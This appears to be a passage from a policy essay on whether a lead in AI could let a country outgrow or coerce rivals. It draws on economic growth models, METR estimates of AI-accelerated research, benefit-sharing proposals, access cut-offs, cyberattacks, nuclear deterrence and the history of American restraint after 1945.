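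No country makes everything it needs, however. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and factories in Taiwan, and the United States would need time to replace them. Davidson replies that a leader with most of the world's output might accept the loss from ending trade. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader would still have the same share of the total. It could also separate its economy gradually, or threaten to separate to get trade terms that let it keep pulling ahead. If economies were doubling every year or faster, it would soon make up what it had lost.

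Davidson finds copying a much more serious objection. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it was given more computing time to answer. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Customers can also train their own models on the answers from a leader's model, and engineers can take apart any robot or chip they can buy.

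The leader's own companies would spread the technology too. An American company could earn a great deal by having its AI teach workers in German factories to build better robots. Because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, many of the new machines would be too. To stop this, the American government would have to block sales that made the country richer.

Copying might still be too slow to stop the lead from widening. Suppose a follower is always five years behind because it needs that long to copy each invention. If the leader's output doubles every 30 years, it is only about 12 per cent higher than the follower's. If it doubles every year, it is 32 times the follower's. A follower with good AI of its own could copy faster, so the outcome depends on whether AI speeds up copying as much as it speeds up invention.

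Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely scenario is a group of democracies extending today's controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also try.

The members of such a bloc would have reason to worry about each other, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared belief in democracy, or a reliable way to make promises, could hold the bloc together. A single country would not have this problem, because its government could stop one part from breaking away.

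### Claiming resources in space

Davidson also argues that a country could take resources that nobody yet controls. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that captured most of the rest would have an economy that no rival on Earth could match.

Being ahead might not be enough to widen the lead. If a country with 60 per cent of world output claimed 60 per cent of the resources in space, its share would stay the same. Its share would grow only if the first to arrive could take nearly everything, and Davidson does not know whether it could. But even a proportionate claim could make a temporary lead permanent. A country that had reached 90 per cent of world output could take 90 per cent of the solar system's resources before others caught up.

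The argument assumes an industry in space that does not exist, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory there. A country with 90 per cent of the world's output might ignore the treaty. But its rivals could see the danger well before it reached that share, and would have good reason to act while they were still strong.

### RAND's model

Davidson's argument is mostly verbal, but *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) puts a similar idea into equations. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Having this advantage does not mean the leader can force other countries to obey.

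The model has a leader and a follower, each of which may be a country or a bloc. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and hardware such as chips, data centres and power. When investment is slow to respond, the model also tracks a gap in other capital. Together, these gaps determine the gap in income.

The gaps can widen each other. Better AI is worth using more widely, and wider use produces experience that improves the AI. Both raise income, which pays for more hardware, and more hardware allows wider use. But the gaps also close as followers copy technology and the leader runs out of new places to use it.

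Suppose that hardware is plentiful. Let x be the gap in quality and z the gap in use, both measured as logarithms, so that zero means the two sides are equal. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, the gaps change at these rates:

- change in x = βz − ax
- change in z = ρx − bz

Here a and b are the rates at which each gap would close by itself, β is how strongly wider use improves the AI, and ρ is how strongly improvements in the AI widen its use. Even if both gaps would close by themselves, the lead grows when β × ρ is greater than a × b. In one of Sytsma's examples, a and b are both 0.2, while β and ρ are both 0.9. The lead grows because 0.81 is greater than 0.04. In another, a and b are both 0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1, so the lead disappears. If a is negative, the quality gap grows by itself, as it would if better AI made AI research faster.

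A shortage of hardware changes the feedback, and slow investment delays it. This gives the model four cases.

| | Plenty of hardware | Too little hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **Investment responds quickly** | The lead widens if AI quality and use reinforce each other faster than copying closes the gaps | The lead widens if the leader's extra income buys hardware quickly enough |
| **Investment responds slowly** | The same condition applies, but the income gap opens later | The lead widens if income, hardware, use and quality keep reinforcing each other despite the delays |

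A hardware shortage holds the leader back at first, but it can later protect the lead, because a richer country can afford to build more than its rival. In a shorter article also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma uses DeepSeek as an example. A follower that learns to train good models cheaply narrows the gap in quality, but it may still have too few data centres to run them throughout its economy.

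### How often the lead became decisive

Nobody knows the values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing the uncertain values at random from wide ranges. Each run covered 20 years, with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months for the leader and investment that responded either quickly or slowly.

The lead eventually closed in about 21 per cent of the runs. In another 28 per cent it was set to keep widening, but slowly, and after 20 years the leader's income was on average about 30 per cent higher than the follower's. In the other 51 per cent, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower. To do that in 20 years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

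With fast investment, lengthening the head start from three months to two years raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 per cent, while the share in which the lead closed stayed near 20 per cent. The length of the head start therefore affected how far ahead the leader got within 20 years much more than whether its lead lasted.

These shares are not probabilities, because many of the dramatic results follow from the range Sytsma chose for the quality gap. In five-eighths of that range, the gap widens by itself. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 were among the roughly 2,500 with a self-widening quality gap. Nearly four-fifths of those 2,500 runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the other 1,500. Most of the hundredfold gaps in the smaller group came from leaders reinvesting their income in hardware.

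The shares at the top of the range depend on three guesses. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress improves technology in general, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after others have copied the rest.

The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so the need for human workers never limits production. If people remained necessary for some tasks, extra AI would add less to output until AI did most of the work. Sytsma finds that this could change the timing of a decisive advantage without ruling it out. The model further assumes that the two economies produce a single kind of good and do not trade it, and that copying does not get easier as the gap grows. If copying did get easier, some leads that grow without limit in the model would stop growing at a very large size. The model also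 assumes that the AI always does what its operators want and that nobody goes to war.

### How much a follower can do

Sytsma also tested two strategies the follower could use once the leader had become five times as rich, applying them to the runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap. Full-stack denial restricts the leader's access to chips, supplies and infrastructure. Ecosystem containment, a milder strategy, uses technical standards and government purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries.

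| Follower's strategy | Gap avoided when AI quality gap widens by itself | Gap avoided when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

The figures in the last column come from only about 80 runs, but they show a large difference between a follower's good chance against a leader that relies on reinvesting its income and its poor chance against one whose AI improves itself. Acting earlier helps. When the quality gap widens by itself, strong denial at the earliest point tested avoids a hundredfold gap about 25 per cent of the time, twice as often as at the fivefold point.

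China could not easily carry out this strategy of denial. It could withhold rare earths, but the United States and its allies control most of the supply of advanced chips. Denial more closely describes what the United States, as the leader, is already doing to China.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Both Davidson's argument and Sytsma's most extreme results depend on AI that improves the next generation of AI. The best evidence that this has begun comes from METR, which interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data over 11 weeks. It found that progress on Anthropic's own index of test scores had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

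Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the current speed-up. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI and found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. But the estimated speed-up falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other companies.

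Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the speed of progress takes a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Models improve through better methods and more training compute. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods also takes compute for experiments. If researchers' work and experiments matter equally, researchers must work four to nine times as fast, which is the square of that figure. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's rough estimate is ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

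Cotra warns that simply extrapolating a compounding acceleration would imply superintelligence within a year. Shortages of compute and good ideas could prevent that. Thomas Kwa, who also works at METR, argues that even instant coding would only double the output of researchers who spend half their time on work that AI cannot speed up. He notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

Evidence from elsewhere is weaker. AI writes more than 75 per cent of Google's production code, but only 11.9 per cent of code changes involved very little human interaction, according to Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of research on self-improving AI. The British government's AI Security Institute says in its *Technical primer* that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds clear acceleration on several measures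 since reasoning models appeared in 2024, but cautions that the acceleration may be limited to tasks whose answers are easy to check.

AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, but this does not show that the American lead over China is growing. Chinese researchers use AI too. If they get the same speed-up a few months later, they might stay the same number of months behind while the gap in capability widens, as in the 1/(T − t) example. The United States could get a larger speed-up because it has far more compute, and so could run more AI researchers and experiments. China could limit how far it falls behind by continuing to learn from American models.

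Turning better AI into a larger economy would take longer still, because someone has to build the robots and power stations. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026), the physicist Damon Binder uses tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate that output could double roughly every year if labour were free. At that steady pace, a country one year behind would have half the leader's output, a large gap but much smaller than the hundredfold gaps in Sytsma's model.

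### Who would want to settle early?

A leader has reason to settle early if its advantage is shrinking and to wait if it is growing. The earlier bargaining example, with 100 units to share, can be reversed to illustrate a growing advantage. The leader's fallback is still 50, but the follower's is 35 this year and will fall to 10 next year as the leader pulls ahead.

Based only on this year's fallbacks, the leader would get 57.5 and the follower 42.5. But the leader can get 70 by waiting until next year. If it loses 5 from a year without a deal, it will reject anything below 65 now, which leaves the follower at most 35. The follower should still take the deal, because it would get only 30 next year. The follower's present strength helps it very little, because both sides know that this strength will not last.

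This weakens one of Ikenberry's main explanations for American restraint, that a victor expects to decline and wants rules that will protect it later. A leader that expects to keep rising doesn't need that protection, though it might still accept limits out of principle or to avoid a war.

The follower has more reason to consider preventive action. Reverse the earlier example of a war, so that the leader's chance of winning rises from 0.5 this year to 0.8 next year, while fighting still costs each side 0.1. The follower can expect 0.4 from fighting now, but no more than 0.3 from peace next year, because the leader would then demand at least 0.7. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a similarly bleak result with a one-off game between the United States and China. Both economies grow most if the two countries cooperate, but each country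 does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Real governments deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them more reason to cooperate.

Nuclear weapons also limit how much power a country can gain from a widening economic lead. The American economy is already more than ten times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot dictate terms to Russia, because Russia could destroy American cities. A much larger economy might eventually produce defences against nuclear attack, but the years spent building them would be especially dangerous, because the rival would know that its own deterrent was about to fail.

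A leader therefore has reasons to settle early even if its lead is growing. Settling could avert a desperate attack and would protect the leader if growth slowed sooner than expected. If the United States needs more than half of the world's output to outgrow China, it also needs allies that will keep trading with it and help stop its technology from spreading. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea supply essential parts of the chip industry, so they could ask for guarantees in return. So a widening lead might encourage an institutional bargain among allies while making one with China less likely.

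The two governments may also disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. American officials could expect better terms next year because of the acceleration at Anthropic, while Chinese officials could expect the terms to move in their favor because test scores have nearly converged. Both governments would then prefer to wait, though at least one would be wrong to expect better terms.

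## What could an AI leader offer, withhold or threaten that America could not?

However long an AI lead lasts, the leader gains leverage only through what it can offer, withhold or threaten. For each of these, AI would work differently from the dollars, goods and bombs America had in the 1940s.

### The Marshall Plan and cheaper gifts

Between April 1948 and the end of 1951, the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan, a little over 1 per cent of American output in those years. Most of it paid for food, fuel, cotton, fertiliser and machinery. Americans could not use the goods they sent to Europe, and Congress had to approve the money each year.

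The aid came with conditions. The recipients had to draw up a joint recovery programme, lower barriers to trade with each other, and try to balance their budgets and stabilise their currencies. A government that received goods as a grant usually sold them at home and put the proceeds into a special account, which it could draw on only with American approval. Western European governments accepted these conditions because they needed the goods. Molotov proposed instead that each country list what it wanted. Britain and France insisted on a joint programme based on information about every country's economy. Moscow feared that this would expose its own economy and loosen its hold on Eastern Europe.

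An AI leader could give some things away at much less cost than America could. Once a company has trained a model, an extra copy costs almost nothing, and the same is true of the design for a medicine or a battery. The leader could give one design to a hundred countries and still have it. Running a model still takes scarce chips and electricity, though, and a recipient needs factories to turn a design into pills. An AI leader could therefore afford a much wider offer than the Marshall Plan, but only of things that consist mostly of knowledge.

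Giving knowledge to a rival may also make the rival stronger. The safest gifts barely affect the balance of power, but they may not change policy. In the late 1950s the American virologist Albert Sabin gave Soviet scientists the virus strains for an oral polio vaccine, and they vaccinated tens of millions of people with it. Both countries gained, since the Soviet results helped show that the vaccine worked, but the arms race went on as before.

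### Benefits in return for restraint

Some researchers want to trade the benefits of AI for limits on dangerous development. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a coalition led by the United States and its democratic allies. Its members would regulate their own most advanced AI to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits of safe AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep high-risk systems away from outsiders, partly by controlling exports of chips and cloud computing. The name comes from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, which offered other countries help with peaceful atomic energy.

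The benefits would compensate members for accepting the rules. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and losing access to advanced chips and models. That penalty would be serious because the United States and its allies account for more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain.

Countries could choose from benefits such as subsidised use of models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power, training and cash. O'Keefe wants the recipients to help design the offer, partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions. The benefits also have to be hard to keep after leaving the coalition, and a country that had received chips or a copy of a model could keep them.

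In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish three things a leader could share. How much leverage each gives the leader depends partly on how easily the leader could take it back.

| What the leader shares | Example | Could the leader take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| The means to develop AI | Computing power, data or training for engineers | Partly. It could close a shared data centre, but engineers would keep their skills |
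| Use of finished models | Lower prices in poor countries | Yes, if the leader's companies run the models |
| Money | A share of AI companies' profits | It could stop future payments |

Countries that want independence would most value having their own chips and engineers, but providing these would leave the leader with the least control afterwards. Clare and colleagues note that some kinds of sharing create dependence, which a leading state might consider an advantage. They also warn that sharing may prove redundant. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and a leader cannot get much in return for something already free.

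These offers would appeal most to countries with little AI of their own. O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join the coalition. China wants the chips, but it would have to accept rules that American allies had largely written. The Soviet Union turned down Bretton Woods and the Marshall Plan partly to avoid that kind of dependence.

### When would a rival give up the race?

*The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), presents a mathematical model of two countries racing towards transformative AI, a breakthrough that permanently changes the strategic situation. It examines when the leader could share technology to get its rival to stop racing.

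Each country has a stock of knowledge, and the leader starts G units ahead. In every period, each country decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1. A country that does research may make a discovery, and it may cause an accident that harms both countries. Each unit of knowledge is worth α per period. The countries split this value if they both have the unit, and the leader keeps all of it if only the leader does. Any new discovery by the leader might be the breakthrough. The winner then gains τ in every later period, while the loser loses κ.

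Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over one older unit of knowledge, so the gap stays at G. If either country breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently. The leader gains a guaranteed victory and avoids accidents in the laggard's laboratories, while the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology for free.

A bigger lead can make the deal easier or harder. If ordinary AI discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up. But if they are worth a lot, it will keep doing research however far behind it is, because the discoveries justify the research on their own. A leader that is far ahead has little fear of losing and may see no reason to share, while a laggard that is close behind has too good a chance of winning to stop. They can agree only if the gap is neither too large nor too small,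 which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect.

In one of their examples, α is 0.9, winning is worth 1 and losing costs 4.

| Gap in discoveries | Would the leader share? | Would the laggard stop? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Race |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Deal |
| 3 or more | No | Yes | Race |

When the penalty for losing falls from 4 to 1, the leader will not share at any gap. Higher stakes make the leader more willing to share in this example because they make it more afraid of a race. But if ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, no deal is possible at any gap.

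The leader could also pay the laggard to stop, but payments can fail where sharing works. The gap grows while the laggard does no research, so the leader will eventually be safe enough to stop paying. A laggard that expects this will start racing shortly before the payments end. A leader that expects that will stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, so they never make the deal. Sharing avoids the problem by keeping the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. In some cases, a sharing deal holds even if the laggard can do research in secret, or if the leader can hide its discoveries.

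Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first American and Soviet proposals dealt only with stopping the spread of weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected, and the superpowers added promises of help with civilian nuclear technology before the UN General Assembly approved the text in June 1968. The objectors were worth persuading because several of them could have built a bomb within about a decade.

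It is hard to say how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of civilian nuclear help persuaded countries not to build a bomb. American protection also gave many of them a reason not to, and some studies find that countries receiving such help are more likely to seek a bomb. The treaty suggests that leading countries can persuade weaker ones to hold back by offering help, but it is weak evidence about rivals, because the Soviet Union was on the side making the offer. The American offer to the Soviet Union, the Baruch Plan, failed.

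The model also leaves out much of what China would worry about. The laggard lets the leader win and cannot sabotage it along the way, and the game then ends with a fixed loss for the laggard. In return for some older technology, China would accept the outcome that Delaney thinks it might attack to prevent. Its leaders would agree only if they thought they could live with losing, which depends on whether they believed American promises about what would come next.

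The model is an argument against waiting too long to make an offer. Aschenbrenner wants the leader to propose a deal once it is clearly going to win. In the Goldilocks cases, however, a leader that far ahead no longer has a selfish reason to share, so it would need another reason, such as fear of an attack or of accidents in its rival's laboratories.

### Switching off access

In the 1940s the United States could refuse to send more help, but it could seldom take back what it had already sent. When Lend-Lease ended, Soviet drivers went on using their American trucks.

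Stopping future deliveries could still influence an ally. In December 1948, after Dutch troops attacked the Indonesian republic, the United States suspended the Marshall aid meant for the Dutch East Indies. The next spring, Secretary of State Dean Acheson warned the Dutch that Congress was unlikely to pay for their rearmament without a settlement. The Netherlands recognised Indonesia's independence in December 1949, though guerrilla war and pressure from the United Nations also contributed.

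AI companies can stop a service that customers are already using. A hosted model runs on computers the company controls, so the company can refuse a customer's next request at any moment. The owner of a rented chip can also cut off the renter's access. A chip the customer has bought keeps working, as the trucks did, unless manufacturers find a way to build in limits on its use.

The American order of June 2026 against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how quickly access to AI can be cut off. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived on 12 June and gave no details of the security concern. It covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after releasing them.

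Officials then restored access gradually. "Trusted" American firms regained access to Mythos two weeks after the ban (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026), and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Some early testers, including the American firms Dragos and Cisco, kept a preview version of Mythos throughout the ban, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost access (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). The government also held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for a time. By mid-July it was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, 2026).

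This shows that the American government can cut its allies off, but not that it can get anything by doing so, because the order concerned the models' safeguards and made no demand of any foreign government. The order was also clumsy, since it stopped Americans from using the models too.

### How middle powers could respond

How much a country would suffer from losing access to the leader's AI models depends on what else it can use. Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, call the gap between the best models and open or other cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". They expect middle powers to be most vulnerable to losing access if progress is fast and the premium is large. They mainly advise middle powers to control something that the United States needs for its own AI, as the Netherlands does with chipmaking machines. A country that did so could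 respond to a cut-off by withholding its own supplies.

An essay from Forethought lists other ways for middle powers to protect their access. They could host secure data centres for American companies in return for guarantees, buy large stakes in the companies, or use the models so widely that cutting them off would be expensive. They could also threaten to sell chips and chipmaking machines to China instead. Its most drastic suggestion is that allies demand a way to destroy American data centres if the United States withdraws access after reaching superintelligence.

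Some of these would not have helped in June. Anthropic is an American company, so it had to obey the government's order wherever its customers and computers were, and the government issued the order despite the sales Anthropic would lose. Threatening to turn to China might work for some countries, but Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips, could hardly supply the country most likely to invade it. An ally that prepared to destroy American data centres might also lose American protection.

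Middle powers would have more leverage together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that none can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep some real choice. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls for Britain to help organise them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* describes how Canada is building up its own computing capacity and forming coalitions on particular issues. Leicht and Ball (*The Race Worth Winning*, 2026) think middle powers can compete best in adopting advanced AI in their governments and economies. Adoption could make them richer, but if they relied on hosted American models, losing access would do more damage.

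Open-weight models limit the damage from being cut off, because nobody can switch off a model that a government runs on its own computers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best American model is worth 10 a year to a country and the best downloadable one is worth 7. Without the American model, the country would lose 3 a year plus the trouble of switching, so it should not concede more than that to keep access. If the downloadable model were worth only 2, the country might concede as much as 8 plus the trouble of switching.

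A cut-off may also achieve little if weaker models can do the same work. The June order followed a report that users could get around Fable's safeguards and have it find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but other companies can check its claim by repeating the comparison.

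Withholding access to AI models would get allies to accept modest demands, and larger ones if frontier models gained a larger advantage over the alternatives. Each cut-off would weaken the threat by giving customers a reason to keep a substitute ready. Withholding access would have less effect on a rival like China. The leading American companies do not sell their hosted models there, so Washington has little access to withdraw. It could offer to relax its chip controls, but China already knows how to manage under them.

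### Threats small enough to carry out

The atomic bomb was too destructive to use for small demands. Byrnes wanted a different government in Romania, and Stalin had no reason to think that the United States would destroy a Soviet city to get one. An attack on computer networks can be as limited as the attacker likes. It might slow a ministry's work for a day, damage a factory or black out a region, and the attacker can often deny responsibility.

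AI is making such attacks easier. In June 2026 Anthropic said Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. But Anthropic was describing its own product, and breaking into a monitored military network takes more than finding flaws.

An AI leader could do a lot of damage with cyberattacks, but past attacks have done little to change governments' minds. Around 2009 and 2010, the Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Iran replaced them and kept expanding its nuclear program. In December 2015, hackers linked to Russia cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours, but Ukraine made no concessions.

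Cyberattacks are hard to use as threats partly because they depend on secrecy. A government cannot give in to a threat unless it knows who is making it and what would make it stop, but once it knows, it can search its networks for the attacker or hit back. China could hit back, since American agencies said in February 2024 that Chinese state hackers had got into American energy, water and transport networks, apparently to prepare to disrupt them in a conflict.

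A leader with better cyber weapons could probably delay a rival's projects and might win small concessions, but it would be unlikely to get the rival to accept a settlement the rival disliked. If Chinese models stay four to eight months behind, they will reach the present American level within a year. Each country can also use its models to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems.

The same ability could be worth more to allies as protection. In a government test, Mythos found flaws in classified American systems within hours, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026). European governments wanted the model for their own defence, but at first only a few countries, including Britain, could even evaluate it. An offer to find and fix an ally's weaknesses would resemble the protection that Western Europe sought from NATO in 1949.

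### Reading the other side's messages

Better intelligence can help a negotiator even without threats. At the Washington naval conference of 1921 and 1922, Japan asked for a fleet of large warships 70 per cent the size of America's. American codebreakers read a cable allowing the Japanese delegates to accept 60 per cent if they had to, and the Americans held out for 60.

In the earlier bargaining example, the leader has a fallback of 50 and the rival has a fallback of 35, so splitting the gain equally gives the leader 57.5. The leader can get almost 65 if it learns from spying that the rival would accept anything above 35, and can convincingly refuse to take less. It cannot get more than that, because spying on the rival does not make the rival's fallback worse.

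The United States had some of this advantage in 1945, when it read the cables of many delegations at the San Francisco conference. Soviet messages were much harder to read. American codebreakers made progress with several Soviet systems after the war, but the Soviets changed them in 1948, probably because a spy had warned them.

AI might give a leader a much larger advantage. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* reports that by July 2026 American agencies, including the National Security Agency, were testing Mythos for digital espionage as well as defence. If an AI system found a weakness in a widely used code, its owner might be able to read many governments' messages.

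Such an advantage would be hard to keep, because the leader's own codes would share the weakness. If the leader replaces them, others may guess why and replace theirs. If it does not, a rival that finds the same weakness can read the leader's messages.

Secret intelligence would help an AI leader get a better deal from a rival or an ally, but only if that government was already willing to make one. An ally that discovered the spying might become less willing.

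### Could AI overcome nuclear deterrence?

A leader could make much greater threats if AI could protect it from nuclear retaliation. This would require destroying the rival's weapons before launch, blocking launch orders, shooting down the missiles, or some combination of these.

Countries protect some of their missiles by hiding them in submarines or on vehicles that move around, and AI could help an attacker find them. The Modern War Institute's analysis describes how AI could combine data from many sensors and pick up signs that people would miss, such as tiny changes in water temperature or traces of a submarine's wake. AI could also help attackers disrupt command networks or design better missile defences, and a superintelligence might find methods that nobody has thought of.

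But the rival could use AI to hide its weapons better. Russia and Ukraine already use decoys that look like real equipment to cameras, radar and heat sensors. AI could make decoys more convincing and put false images into an enemy's satellite data. According to the Modern War Institute's analysis, each side is likely to keep adapting, so any decisive advantage might be brief and hard to recognise at the time.

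The attacker would also need almost perfect success. This table shows the chance that at least one launcher survives, assuming the attacker has the same chance of destroying each one and the outcomes are independent.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | At least one of 100 survives | At least one of 300 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | Almost certain |
| 99% | 63% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 10% | 26% |

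In a real attack, the launchers' fates would be correlated, because one good trick might save many of them and one flaw in a command system might disable them all. The attacker could not rehearse the whole attack, so it would have to rely on its own estimate of these chances, even though a single surviving launcher might destroy a city.

A rival that thought its weapons were becoming vulnerable could build more of them, prepare to fire at the first warning, or automate its response. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system for retaliating after an attack has cut off the country's leaders. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch nuclear weapons automatically if an attack endangered its command system. Such measures discourage a disarming attack but make accidental war more likely.

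An AI leader with a lead of four to eight months would be unlikely to overcome deterrence, because it would have to build and test new sensors, weapons and defences as well as invent them. A lead of several years in superintelligence might be enough. The leader would then be in America's position before the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949, when America won few concessions from Stalin. The threat would be greater now, because the United States has far more warheads and knows more about where its targets are. But American presidents might be just as unwilling to kill millions of people over an ordinary dispute.

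A rival that expected to lose its deterrent might strike first, or it might accept terms it would otherwise refuse. American allies would have mixed feelings, because the United States could defend them with less risk to its own cities, but a desperate rival could attack them first.

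## Could other countries trust the leader's promises?

A threat works if other countries believe the leader might carry it out. To agree to a settlement, they must also believe the leader will refrain from using the power it still has after signing.

A promise holds only while the leader would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader could gain 15 by breaking a promise but would lose 20 in trade, goodwill and allied help. Other countries can rely on that promise even if they dislike the leader. If AI later made the leader so strong that it could gain 200, a penalty of 20 would not stop it. The penalty might also shrink, because a leader that needed its partners less would lose less by offending them.

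### How America limited its own power after 1945

In Ikenberry's theory, such limits are half of a bargain with weaker states, but he admits that the United States tried to lock others into institutions while "leaving itself as unencumbered as possible". It succeeded more in some institutions than in others.

In the International Monetary Fund, a member's votes depend mostly on how much money it contributes. The United States began with about a third of the votes, so the other members could outvote it on ordinary questions if they united. But changing members' contributions required four-fifths of the votes, so the United States could block any change. As the American share fell, members raised the threshold for the most important decisions to 85 per cent. The Bretton Woods Project (2020), a group that monitors the Fund and the World Bank, puts the American share at 16.52 per cent, which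 is still enough for a veto because the other members together hold only 83.48 per cent.

Sceptics conclude that the voting rules preserved American control. Leech points out in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund* that the 85 per cent rule also makes it harder for the United States to pass its own policies. To make a major change, it needs members with another 68.48 per cent of the votes to agree. The veto is therefore more useful for keeping existing rules than for making new ones, which suited the United States because it had largely written the existing rules.

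The Fund's rules also did not stop the United States from abandoning its main monetary promise, which was to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. By 1971 those governments held far more dollars than American gold could cover. That August, Richard Nixon ended the exchange without consulting them. Keeping the promise could have cost the United States most of its remaining gold, and its allies had no way to force it to continue the exchange.

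The United Nations Charter forbids countries from attacking each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. The United States accepted this rule but kept the power to veto any attempt by the Council to enforce it against America. The United States cast no vetoes until 1970, because it could usually count on a majority. In 1986 it vetoed a resolution calling on it to obey a World Court judgment over its support for rebels in Nicaragua.

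Demobilisation limited American power more directly. The armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in mid-1945 to about 1.6 million two years later, too few to dominate Europe by force. But American families wanted the soldiers home, so other countries could infer little about the government's intentions from the cuts. Demobilisation also left the atomic bombs and the navy in place, and made Western Europeans more afraid that the Americans would desert them.

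Allies could also try to influence decisions in Washington. Deudney and Ikenberry (1999) argue in *The nature and sources of liberal international order* that American politics has so many centres of power, and conducts so much of its business in public, that allies could lobby it and were seldom surprised. The sudden end of Lend-Lease did surprise them, however, and access did not guarantee influence. In November 1950 Truman told reporters that his government was considering the use of atomic bombs in Korea, and Attlee flew to Washington. Truman privately promised to consult him first, but American officials kept the promise out of the final statement, which said only that Truman wished to keep him informed. Britain had held a veto over American use of the bomb under a secret agreement of 1943, but gave it up in January 1948 after American senators learned of it and objected.

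### NATO and the troops in Europe

NATO addressed allies' fear that the United States would desert them. The 1949 treaty commits each member to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, but lets it respond with "such action as it deems necessary", so Congress kept its say over whether to fight. The promise became more believable in 1951, when Truman sent four more divisions to Europe. A Soviet invasion would then have killed thousands of Americans, which a president could hardly have ignored.

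In *The “Rules-Based International Order”*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg (2025) accepts that NATO made the American commitment firmer but finds that it did little to restrain the United States. During the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1962, American officials planned with Britain and France but were ready to act alone, and had a separate American command in Europe for that purpose. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, called NATO a device for disguising American control.

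In Trachtenberg's account, the allies restrained the Americans by refusing their demands. In 1950 the United States threatened to withhold combat troops unless the Europeans accepted rapid West German rearmament. The Europeans refused, and Washington changed course because it needed them against the Soviet Union. Deudney and Ikenberry put more weight on NATO itself, whose joint planning and command made it hard to leave. Trachtenberg's cases are more worrying for AI. If allies could refuse because America needed them, a leader whose AI replaced their factories and soldiers would have less reason to listen.

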